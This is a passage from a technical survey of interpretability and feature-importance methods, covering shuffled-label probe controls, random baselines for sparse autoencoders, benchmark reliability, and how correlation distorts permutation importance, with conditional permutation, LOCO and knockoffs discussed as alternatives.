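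The method is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents it as a baseline for probe accuracy. Recent studies often design the control to rule out a shortcut in their own data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes reported for the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffled labels with a classifier given only short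 character sequences from the text. The classifier's performance measures how much a probe could learn from the wording alone.

Some probes, such as difference-in-means probes, have little capacity to memorise. To build one, a researcher subtracts the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another, and applies the resulting direction to new data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) argues that shuffling labels isn't the only suitable control for such probes, but that work on them lacks the discipline of the older probing literature.

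Even a simple probe's score can be inflated if the researcher tries it at every layer and reports the best result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports probes that predict whether a model's answers to medical questions are correct. With shuffled labels, the average AUC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 of guessing, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style. The real probes scored 0.710 to 0.770, so the lowest score beats the shuffled average by 0.22 but the shuffled best layer by only 0.09. A researcher who reports the best layer should compare it with the best layer under shuffled labels.

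### Readable latents in a random network

Researchers also use scores to judge whether an SAE has found meaningful concepts. In automated interpretability, one language model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a short description. The same model or a second one then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active. The score measures how accurate these predictions are.

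In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on versions with random weights, and on a control that replaced each token's representation with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. They scored 100 latents from each SAE. At the largest model size, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across layers, while the noise control scored near chance. At the smallest size, random networks scored lower than the trained one.

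Defenders of SAEs replied in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE ...*. One commenter pointed out that SAEs trained on random networks contain many latents that each respond to a single token. These are the easiest latents to describe, because "active on this token" predicts their activity almost perfectly. Commenters also cited a test that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic's researchers found single-token latents, such as one for "span", but couldn't make much sense of the rest.

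Measurements by Heap and colleagues support this reply. They calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if later latents stand for more abstract concepts, while in random models the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They also cite earlier work on chess games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from training. Both sides can therefore agree that the latents differ in ways the average score doesn't show. For an auditor, a high score means that a latent's description predicts its activity, but it gives little reason to think that the model learned to compute the concept.

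### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised part of the SAE. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random, and another fixed the encoder's weights at random. A "soft-frozen" baseline allowed the decoder's directions to change, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The main experiments used a dictionary of 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

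The table gives averages over three training runs for one type of SAE. Probing measures how well the best one or five latents identify a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering other facts about it.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
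|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. They suggest that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, since some of tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance. Unlike the correlations in the noise calculation above, these can persist on new prompts, because a random direction can correlate with a concept that the activations really contain. Testing on fresh data therefore removes correlations caused by noise but doesn't remove this advantage of a large dictionary.

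However, the claim of a match is too strong. The probing score in the headline comparison (0.69 against 0.72) comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score (0.73 against 0.72) from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline does well on every measure. Picking the best of three baselines for each measure is itself a small search. In Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests across several models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality.

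The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the limit leaves plenty of room for learning. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers that maximum from 0.6 to 0.31, but the editing score fell only to 0.681. The encoder could still learn freely in both decoder baselines. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

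Korznikov and colleagues have since narrowed their conclusion. In the February 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the current version, they describe the results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. In their September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues accept that high scores can arise from directions that barely move from their random start. They therefore grade claims about features by the strength of the evidence, with interventions on the model near the top.

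### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and compared scores with known correct features in synthetic data. Two measures failed badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents that matter most to one concept and checks whether probes for related concepts still work. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether removing latents can correct a biased probe. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAE trained.

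The most reliable measure was a version of probing that uses 113 data sets instead of the original five, but even this had difficulty distinguishing similar SAEs. On several other measures, the best of four variants was different in each of three training runs. Chanin also estimated that a difference between two single runs must exceed 0.016 for automated interpretability, or 0.035 for the original one-latent probing, to be larger than the noise from reseeding. These estimates come from another SAE, but they suggest that the probing gap of 0.03 in Korznikov and colleagues' headline comparison is too small to interpret from a single run.

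Some researchers now build a random baseline into the measure. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, listed at ICML 2026, compares the similarity of dictionaries from different training runs with the similarity expected between random dictionaries. In some experiments with limited computing power, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the dictionaries' similarity was within 1.5% of the random baseline.

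A description can also be accurate without being specific to one latent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents labelled by human experts and found only 235 distinct labels. Of these latents, 82.1% shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The usual scores don't penalise this because they test each description against one latent at a time. McCann proposes testing whether a description distinguishes a latent from its closest neighbours, which takes roughly 32 times as much computation. Knockoffs, which are synthetic decoys for latents, address the separate problem of chance associations with a behaviour.

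### Do Shapley values favour varied or frequently active features?

A variable has high entropy when it takes many values about equally often. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, describes SHAP as biased towards high-entropy features. The evidence for this bias, including the tests by Zhu and colleagues, comes only from tree models, so extending the claim to neural networks is an argument by analogy.

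The bias plausibly carries over when a network takes a categorical variable as input, because the network usually learns separate weights for each category. A linear model fitted to a noise variable with $K$ categories explains an average of $(K-1)/(n-1)$ of the outcome's variance in the training data, the same share as in the tree calculation. The variable would then be assigned importance by its Shapley value, as the passenger ID was. A network could overfit in the same way, although training methods that limit the size of the weights would reduce the effect. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping ages into different ranges can change the importance SHAP gives to age, but this doesn't establish that more values lead to a higher score.

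Frequency affects importance scores because analysts often average absolute scores over many inputs, which multiplies a feature's typical effect when active by how often it is active. A latent with an effect of 5 on one prompt in 10,000 averages 0.0005, so it ranks below a latent with an effect of 0.01 on half of all prompts, which averages 0.005. The average is a correct measure of total influence on ordinary prompts, but a poor guide for an auditor looking for a behaviour that occurs only under rare conditions.

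Experiments on SAEs show a bias towards frequent features, though they don't involve Shapley values. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, yet explained 71% of the variance. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) tests whether latents in GPT-2 stay active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. The SAEs in the paper allow only a fixed number of latents to be active at once, and rare latents often rank barely high enough to be included. Raising that number from 32 to 128 reduced the chance that a rare latent stayed active after rewording from 0.645 to 0.497. In a related test, common latents stayed active more than 95% of the time. An auditor who tries several phrasings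 of a prompt may therefore see the common latents nearly every time and a rare one only about half the time, even if the model represents the same meaning throughout.

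## Why does correlation distort permutation importance, and in which direction?

Correlation can push a permutation score up or down. When two variables carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on one of them, split its reliance between them, or give them large opposing weights that mostly cancel out. These models can all predict equally well, but the variables' scores differ greatly from one model to another. Shuffling also pairs values that never occur together in the data, so the score depends partly on how the model responds to unrealistic inputs.

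### Three models that agree on all real data

Suppose a machine has two thermometers that always show the same reading. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the readings, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An analyst wants to predict an outcome that equals the temperature plus random noise. The three models below make identical predictions on all the data because $x_1 = x_2$ in every example, and their predictions could differ only if the two readings differed.

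| Model | Prediction when both readings are 1 | Prediction when $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $5x_1 - 4x_2$ | 1 | −9 | 50 | 32 |

To derive the scores, let $\beta_j$ be a linear model's weight on $x_j$, and let $r = y - f(x)$ be its error before shuffling. Shuffling replaces $x_j$ with $x_j'$, a value from another example, which changes the prediction by $\beta_j(x_j' - x_j)$. The rise in squared error is therefore

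$$P_j = E\big[(r - \beta_j(x_j' - x_j))^2\big] - E[r^2] = \beta_j^2\,E\big[(x_j' - x_j)^2\big] - 2\beta_j\,E\big[r(x_j' - x_j)\big].$$

The last term is zero if the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with $x_j$, which holds for a linear model fitted by least squares. The old and new values are independent draws from the same distribution, so their average squared difference is twice the variance:

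$$P_j = 2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j).$$

The correlation between the variables doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only through its effect on the weights.

All three models make the same errors on every example, so the data cannot determine which one is learned. Yet the score of $x_1$ is a hundred times higher in the third model than in the second. Which model is learned therefore depends on the training method. For example, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights favours the equal split, because the equal split has the smallest sum of squares of any pair of weights that add up to 1.

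Real variables are rarely identical, but near-duplicates cause almost the same problem. With a correlation of 0.999 between the two readings, 100 examples, and a noise variance of 1, each least-squares weight would have a standard error of about 2.2. The analyst could easily get fitted weights of 3 and −2 even if the true weights were 1 and 0.

### How correlated variables share credit

In *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) used the formula to work out how correlation changes the scores when the model is the best possible one. Suppose $p$ standardised variables each have covariance $\tau$ with the outcome and correlation $c$ with one another. By symmetry, the best linear model gives them all the same weight $\beta$. Each variable's covariance with the outcome consists of $\beta$ from its own effect and $c\beta$ from each of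 the other $p-1$ variables, so

$$\tau = \beta\,[1 + (p-1)c] \;\Rightarrow\; P_j = 2\left(\frac{\tau}{1 + (p-1)c}\right)^2.$$

If a variable's covariance with the outcome is $\tau = 0.7$, it has a permutation importance of 0.98 on its own. When the correlation between variables is $c = 0.5$, and each has that same covariance with the outcome, its importance falls to 0.44 if it's one of two correlated variables and to 0.03 if it's one of ten.

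Sharing also reduces the total score. In the second thermometer model, each reading has half the weight of the single reading in the first model, so it gets a quarter of the score, because the score is proportional to the square of the weight. The two scores add up to 1 instead of 2. With ten identical thermometers and equal weights, the total would be 0.2. An analyst can recover the full score by shuffling the readings as a group, so that each example receives all of its readings from the same other example. The group then scores 2 in all three models above, because the shuffled readings still agree with each other.

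Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, argue that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit shouldn't change which factor looks important. Under permutation importance, this kind of duplication can change the ranking. Gregorutti and colleagues simulated two variables that each had a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, alongside four independent variables that each had a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The formula gives 0.27 to each of the correlated pair and 0.72 to each of the four, and a random forest also ranked the pair lower. They then repeatedly removed the least important variable, retrained the forest and recalculated the scores. Once one of the pair had been removed, the other rose to the top of the ranking, as the formula predicts (0.98, against 0.72 for each of the four).

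In some data sets, correlation between variables makes all of them look unimportant. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a worked example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, trains a random forest on breast cancer data. The forest is 97% accurate on test data, but shuffling any one variable lowers its accuracy on the training data by at most 1.2 percentage points, because the forest can get much the same information from the others. A forest retrained on only one variable from each correlated group is still 97% accurate on test data.

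Negative correlation instead raises permutation importance. If two variables each have a covariance of 0.4 with the outcome, their importance is 0.32 each when they are independent, but 1.28 each when their correlation is −0.5. The two tend to offset each other, so the model must put larger weights on both.

### Combinations that never occur

Correlation can also inflate a score when the true weights stay the same. If two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.9, their standardised values differ by more than 1 in only 2.5% of real examples. After an analyst shuffles one of them, this rises to 48%. Many shuffled examples are therefore *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model has to extrapolate. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that shuffling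 can even produce impossible combinations, such as a child who is retired.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, measured the effect on simulated data with a known correct ranking. The outcome was

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon,$$

where each variable was spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise $\varepsilon$ had a standard deviation of 0.1. All the variables were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network to 2,000 examples, and averaged the rankings over 50 repetitions.

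Without correlation, all three models ranked the variables in the order of their coefficients, with the first five tied. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear model kept that ranking. The random forest and the neural network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$. Ranking them above $x_9$ is a large error, since the formula gives $x_9$ a score 44% higher than that of $x_1$.

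In a second experiment, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and tried samples of 100 to 5,000 examples. In small samples, even a weak correlation made permutation importance rank the pair above the variables with a coefficient of 1. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

To explain the inflation, Hooker and colleagues used a simpler case in which $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$, and $x_2$ has no effect on $y$ but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. A random forest considers only a random selection of variables at each split, so some trees split on $x_2$ as a substitute for $x_1$. This has little effect on predictions for real data, where the two values are close. But suppose an example has $x_1 = x_2 = 0.1$, and shuffling changes $x_2$ to 0.9. The training data contain almost no examples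 like this. A tree that splits on $x_1$ groups it with examples where both values are low and predicts about 0.1, while a tree that splits on $x_2$ groups it with examples where both are high and predicts about 0.9. The forest averages its trees, so its prediction rises even though the correct answer is still 0.1.

Neural networks extrapolated less predictably. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on data of this kind, and the networks' predictions varied much more in the regions without data. This variation can push predictions up or down, but squared error penalises both, so it raises the importance score on average.

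Extrapolation only partly explains why $x_1$ and $x_2$ both gained importance in the ten-variable experiment, where both affect the outcome. Hooker and colleagues add that because the two variables move together, they produce a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on at least one of them more often.

Flexible models don't always inflate the scores. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-variable experiment with different software, their neural network explained about 99% of the variance in new data, and its scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ stayed close to their values without correlation. Only the random forest, which explained 85%, inflated them. The network had apparently learned something close to the true linear relationship, which also holds in the empty regions.

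The forest did better on a data set of Boston house prices. The worst inflation there came from a linear regression that included products of pairs of variables and explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. Shuffling the land-zoning variable raised this model's squared error by about 220, whereas predicting the average price for every house would give an error of only about 84. The variable's importance score fell from about 220 to about 0.7 when Borgonovo and colleagues chose replacement values that were consistent with the other variables. A forest's errors can't grow as large, because it averages outcomes from its training data and its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes.

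SHAP can have the same problem, since it also evaluates the model on mixtures of examples. For one house with a predicted price of $6,000, SHAP attributed $448,000 to the local tax rate. The calculation included a combination of feature values for which the model predicted a price of about minus $1 million.

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test for this kind of extrapolation in random forests. The test measures how far a shuffled example lies from the training examples in the leaves it reaches, and compares this with the distance after shuffling an added noise variable. It reliably flagged strongly correlated variables in small simulations, but it loses power when there are many variables, because distances become similar in high dimensions.

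### Why two earlier studies seemed to disagree

Before Hooker and colleagues' work, researchers had reached apparently opposite conclusions about how correlation affects random forests. Strobl and colleagues (2008) reported that trees prefer correlated variables at early splits, which inflates their permutation importance. Nicodemus and Malley (2009) reported that trees prefer uncorrelated variables, and that permutation importance is unbiased when no variable predicts the outcome. Strobl then joined Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues on a larger simulation study, *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010), which found that both accounts were right about different parts of the problem.

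One simulation study used 500 data sets of 2,000 examples, with twelve predictors. Four predictors had a correlation of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were independent, three with coefficients of −5, −5 and −2 and the rest with coefficients of 0. The fourth correlated variable has no effect of its own, but its covariance with the outcome is $0.9 \times (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8$, which gives a correlation of 0.78. An independent variable with a coefficient of −5 has a correlation of only −0.36 with the outcome.

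A tree compares the variables one at a time at its first split, so it tends to pick one of the four correlated variables. The other three then add less, so the tree uses the strong independent variables slightly more often over all its splits.

The permutation scores fell between the results of regressions on each variable separately and a regression on all of them together. When the trees considered one randomly chosen variable at each split, the fourth correlated variable, whose coefficient was zero, scored higher than independent variables with the same coefficient. When the trees chose from eight variables, the scores moved closer to the true coefficients, although the correlated variables often still scored higher than the independent ones.

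When none of the variables predicted the outcome, correlation raised the scores by only about 0.014, which Nicodemus and colleagues call negligible. The inflation from correlation therefore can't be detected by comparing scores with those from shuffled outcomes, the method that exposes the bias towards many-valued variables. Shuffling removes the signal that correlated variables share, so the inflation is missing from the null baseline.

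Nicodemus and colleagues also question whether the inflation is always a bias. Nearby genetic markers tend to be correlated, and high scores for a whole cluster can help a researcher find the region that contains the causal variant. The same scores could mislead a researcher who wants to know which marker in the cluster has the effect.

### When the question is what the model does

Permutation importance measures *marginal importance*, because it replaces a variable's values without regard to the other variables' values. Whether correlation biases the score depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Hooker and colleagues compare the fitted model's score with the score the true relationship would give, and by that standard the forest overrates $x_1$ and $x_2$. They distinguish this from a "model audit", in which the analyst takes the fitted model as fixed and only summarises its behaviour.

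There is a good case that the marginal score is right for an audit of that kind. A forest that splits on $x_2$ responds to it, just as the forest that split on passenger IDs responded to them. The scores of 50 and 32 also correctly describe the model $5x_1 - 4x_2$. If one thermometer failed, that model would make much larger errors than the other two models, and the analyst could have anticipated this from the high scores.

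*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) also takes the fitted model as given, and argues that underrating correlated variables is as serious a problem as extrapolation. In a linear model, changing $x_1$ by one unit changes the output by $\beta_1$, however strongly $x_1$ is correlated with $x_2$. Zhu and Apley therefore want the score of a standardised variable to depend only on its own weight. They reject the requirement that scores add up to the variance of the model's output, because two variables with equal weights and a correlation close to −1 would then both score about zero, even though changing either one alone would move the output. However, they don't defend ordinary permutation importance for models that extrapolate badly, and their own method adds up the effects of small changes made close to real examples.

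Changing the definition of importance can reverse a ranking. In one of Foote and Krizanc's simulations, the outcome was the sum of eight variables, so all eight should tie if ranked by coefficient. Six of the variables were correlated in two groups of three, and permutation importance ranked the two independent variables last. Foote and Krizanc consider those two the most important because they rank first by *conditional importance*, which counts only the information that a variable doesn't share with others.

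The definition of permutation importance can also vary between software packages. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, proved that the versions in the main random forest packages converge to different quantities as the sample grows, so two analysts using different packages could disagree even with unlimited data.

An auditor who wants to know what a model does also has to decide which inputs matter. Some unusual combinations of inputs can occur in use, for example when a thermometer fails or a user writes a prompt that separates two things that always appeared together in training, so the model's response to them is worth measuring. Other combinations won't occur, such as a loan application from a retired child, and a score that depends on the model's response to them is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use.

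## What do conditional methods measure instead, and what do they cost?

Conditional methods measure how much a variable adds to the information in the other variables. Even a variable that the model relies on heavily can therefore score close to zero if the others carry nearly the same information. Most of these methods replace the variable's values with ones that are plausible given the rest of the example, so the model seldom has to extrapolate. These methods also usually need at least one extra model, either of how the variables depend on each other or of the outcome without the variable.

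### Shuffling among similar examples

Ordinary shuffling separates a variable from the outcome, but also from the other predictors. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, pointed out that it therefore tests two things at once. Write $Z$ for the other predictors and $\perp$ for "is independent of". Shuffling $x_j$ leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged only if

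$$x_j \perp (y, Z),$$

so a positive score is evidence against this combined hypothesis. Correlation between $x_j$ and $Z$ is enough to make it false, even if $x_j$ reveals nothing new about $y$. Analysts usually want to test $x_j \perp y \mid Z$ instead, which says that $x_j$ is independent of the outcome among examples with the same $Z$.

For example, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher death rates. Both rates are higher in hospitals that treat sicker patients, and the link disappears when researchers compare patients who are equally ill. The complication rate therefore adds little to a prediction of death rates that already uses severity of illness.

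To test the conditional hypothesis, an analyst can shuffle $x_j$ only among examples with similar values of $Z$. Strobl and colleagues use the forest's own cut points to define these groups. For each tree, they take the cut points on the variables correlated with $x_j$ and extend each cut across the whole data set to form a grid. They shuffle $x_j$ within each cell, measure the loss of accuracy on out-of-bag examples, and average over the trees. If $x_j$ is income and a tree cuts age at 30 and 60, the method shuffles incomes only among people in the same age band.

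They tested this on a simulation with twelve predictors, much like the one Nicodemus and colleagues used two years later. Across 500 data sets, ordinary permutation importance greatly overrated the four correlated predictors. Shuffling within cells gave the two strongest of them almost the same score as two independent predictors with equally large coefficients. It still overrated the correlated predictors with small or zero coefficients, but by much less.

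On real data, the change mainly affected the middle of the ranking. In a forest trained on 310 amino acid sequences, one chemical property rose from 11th place to 7th. It overtook two others that were correlated with influential variables.

### How the target changes

The size of the change is easy to calculate for a correct linear model. Suppose $f = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, where both variables are standardised and normally distributed with correlation $r$. Ordinary permutation gives $x_1$ a score of $2b_1^2$, as before. For the conditional score, split $x_1$ into a part that $x_2$ predicts and a remainder:

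$$x_1 = r x_2 + e, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e) = 1 - r^2.$$

A conditional replacement keeps $rx_2$ and draws a new remainder $e'$, so the prediction changes by $b_1(e' - e)$ and the squared error rises by

$$C_1 = b_1^2\,E[(e'-e)^2] = 2b_1^2(1-r^2).$$

The analyst could instead drop $x_1$ and refit the model. The best remaining predictor is $(b_2 + rb_1)x_2$, which misses only $b_1e$, so the squared error rises by

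$$D_1 = b_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e) = b_1^2(1-r^2).$$

This is half the conditional score, because dropping the variable removes the information in $e$, while replacing it also adds a wrong value.

With $r = 0.9$, the conditional score is 19% of the ordinary one. With more than two variables, $r^2$ becomes the share of the variance of $x_1$ that the other variables jointly explain. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional scores for the ten-variable experiment of Hooker and colleagues. The correlation of 0.9 lowers the score of $x_1$ from 0.167 to 0.033. A variable with half the coefficient of $x_1$ scores about 0.04 and so outranks it.

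In the example with two identical thermometers, each reading determines the other, so a conditional replacement changes nothing. Both readings score zero in all three models, including $5x_1 - 4x_2$. The models no longer get conflicting scores, but an analyst who looked only at these scores would conclude that none of the models used temperature.

Hooker and Mentch (2019) call this loss of importance the "compensation effect" in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, an early version of the paper by Hooker and colleagues. They suggest dividing the score by the lost factor, $1-r^2$, but this is exact only for linear models and magnifies small errors when the factor is close to zero. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of variables together and retrain, but 100 variables form 4,950 pairs.

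In the simulation by Strobl and colleagues, four predictors all have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, so any three explain 87% of the variance of the fourth. By the formula, an exact conditional score for a strong correlated predictor would be only 13% of the score for an independent predictor with the same coefficient. Shuffling within cells made the two scores almost equal, probably because the cells were wide enough for values to move much further than an exact replacement would allow. Strobl and colleagues count this as a success because they judge the scores by the coefficients, but the correlated predictors' scores were still far too high as measures of conditional importance.

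### Leaving a variable out

Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, applies the idea of dropping a variable to any learning method ("covariate" is another word for predictor). *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) describes the procedure. The analyst trains a model on part of the data, trains a second model on the same examples without $x_j$, and compares their errors on new examples. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines the target quantity as

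$$\psi_j = E\big[\ell(\mu_{-j}(X_{-j}), Y) - \ell(\mu(X), Y)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the full model, $\mu_{-j}$ is the model without $x_j$, and $\ell$ is the loss. With squared error, dividing $\psi_j$ by the variance of the outcome gives the fall in $R^2$, the share of variance that the model explains.

LOCO compares the original model with one retrained without the variable, so neither model has to make predictions for unrealistic inputs. But the result doesn't describe one fixed model. If the original model relies on $x_1$ and the retrained one can use $x_2$ just as well, $x_1$ scores near zero. LOCO therefore shows whether good predictions need the variable, not whether a particular model uses it. Scoring 100 variables also takes 101 rounds of training, and retraining a large language model once for every feature would take far too much compute.

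Hooker and Mentch used a related method on records of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 variables. They shuffled one variable at a time and trained a new random forest on the shuffled data. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation importance but quite unimportant after retraining. The public data set also includes a "feels-like" temperature, which may explain the difference. The result after retraining doesn't show that weather has no effect on rentals.

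Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, avoid retraining. Their score, *conditional predictive impact*, replaces a variable with a *knockoff*, a synthetic copy that has the same relationships with the other variables but no additional information about the outcome. For each example $i$ outside the training data, they calculate how much the model's loss rises when it receives the knockoff $\tilde{x}_j$ in place of $x_j$. The score is the average rise, and a one-sided t-test compares it with zero:

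$$\Delta_i = L(f, \tilde{z}_i) - L(f, z_i), \qquad \text{CPI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i, \qquad t = \frac{\text{CPI}}{s/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the original example, $\tilde{z}_i$ is the example with the knockoff, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the $\Delta_i$. If the loss rises by 0.02 on average over 400 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $t = 2$ and the p-value is about 0.02. The test also works for groups of variables, so it could detect the two thermometers as a pair.

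### How knockoffs limit false discoveries

A shuffled copy of a variable isn't a good decoy, because it has lost its correlation with the other variables. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, set out two conditions for a better one. Let $X$ be the original variables and $\tilde{X}$ their knockoffs. For every set $S$ of variables,

$$(X, \tilde{X})_{\text{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde{X}), \qquad \tilde{X} \perp Y \mid X.$$

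The first condition, exchangeability, means that swapping any of the variables with their own knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the inputs unchanged. For example, if someone swapped the income column with its knockoff, no analysis of the inputs alone could reveal the swap. The other condition holds automatically if the analyst builds the knockoffs without using the outcomes.

The analyst then trains a model on the originals and knockoffs together and calculates an importance score for each. Let $W_j$ be the score of variable $j$ minus the score of its knockoff. An irrelevant variable is interchangeable with its knockoff, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of variables that score $-t$ or lower therefore gives a slightly pessimistic estimate of how many of those that score $t$ or higher are irrelevant. Call these two counts $N_-(t)$, for scores at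 or below $-t$, and $N_+(t)$, for scores at or above $t$ among all the variables. The false discovery rate is the expected share of selected variables that are irrelevant. To keep it at or below a chosen level $q$, the analyst selects every variable that scores at least $t$, using the smallest positive $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q.$$

Suppose $q = 0.1$, and that at some value of $t$, 30 variables have $W_j \ge t$ and two have $W_j \le -t$. The ratio is $(1 + 2)/30 = 0.1$, so the analyst can report all 30 and expect about three or fewer to be false. If no variable falls below $-t$, the ratio is still one divided by the number of discoveries, so the method has to report at least ten variables or none. Watson and Wright object that the threshold needs many variables to work reliably, while their own test can assess a single variable.

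The guarantee holds for any sample size and any relationship between the variables and the outcome. Standard methods can fail badly under the same conditions. When Candès and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with 200 variables to 500 examples, a conventional 5% test flagged an irrelevant variable about 17% of the time. On genetic data for Crohn's disease, using knockoffs yielded twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

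In exchange, the theory assumes that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the input variables. Candès and colleagues say this shifts what the analyst must know from how the outcome depends on the inputs to how the inputs are distributed. This makes sense in genetics, where researchers understand how genes vary much better than how they cause disease, and wherever unlabelled examples are plentiful.

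Strong correlation still makes relevant variables hard to find. If two normal variables have a correlation of 0.9 and the analyst gives both the same correlation with their own knockoffs, exchangeability requires that shared correlation to be at least 0.8. The method then has little chance of distinguishing a relevant variable from its knockoff. When some variables exactly determine others, the definition of relevance itself fails. Candès and colleagues give the example of an outcome that depends on $x_1 + x_2$, with a third variable equal to $x_1 - x_2$. Any two of the three variables determine the other, so all three count as irrelevant. Adding even the slightest noise to the third variable makes $x_1$ and $x_2$ relevant again.

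Candès and colleagues also propose a *conditional randomization test*, which redraws one variable many times from its conditional distribution and recalculates the importance score each time. In their simulations, this test found more of the true signals than knockoffs did. But the number of recalculations grows at least in proportion to the number of variables, and each recalculation may require fitting a new model.

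### The dispute over Shapley values

Researchers who use Shapley values face the same choice when they decide what the model's output should be if only the features in a set $S$ are present. The marginal version fills in the absent features without regard to the present ones, while the conditional version uses values that are likely given the present ones:

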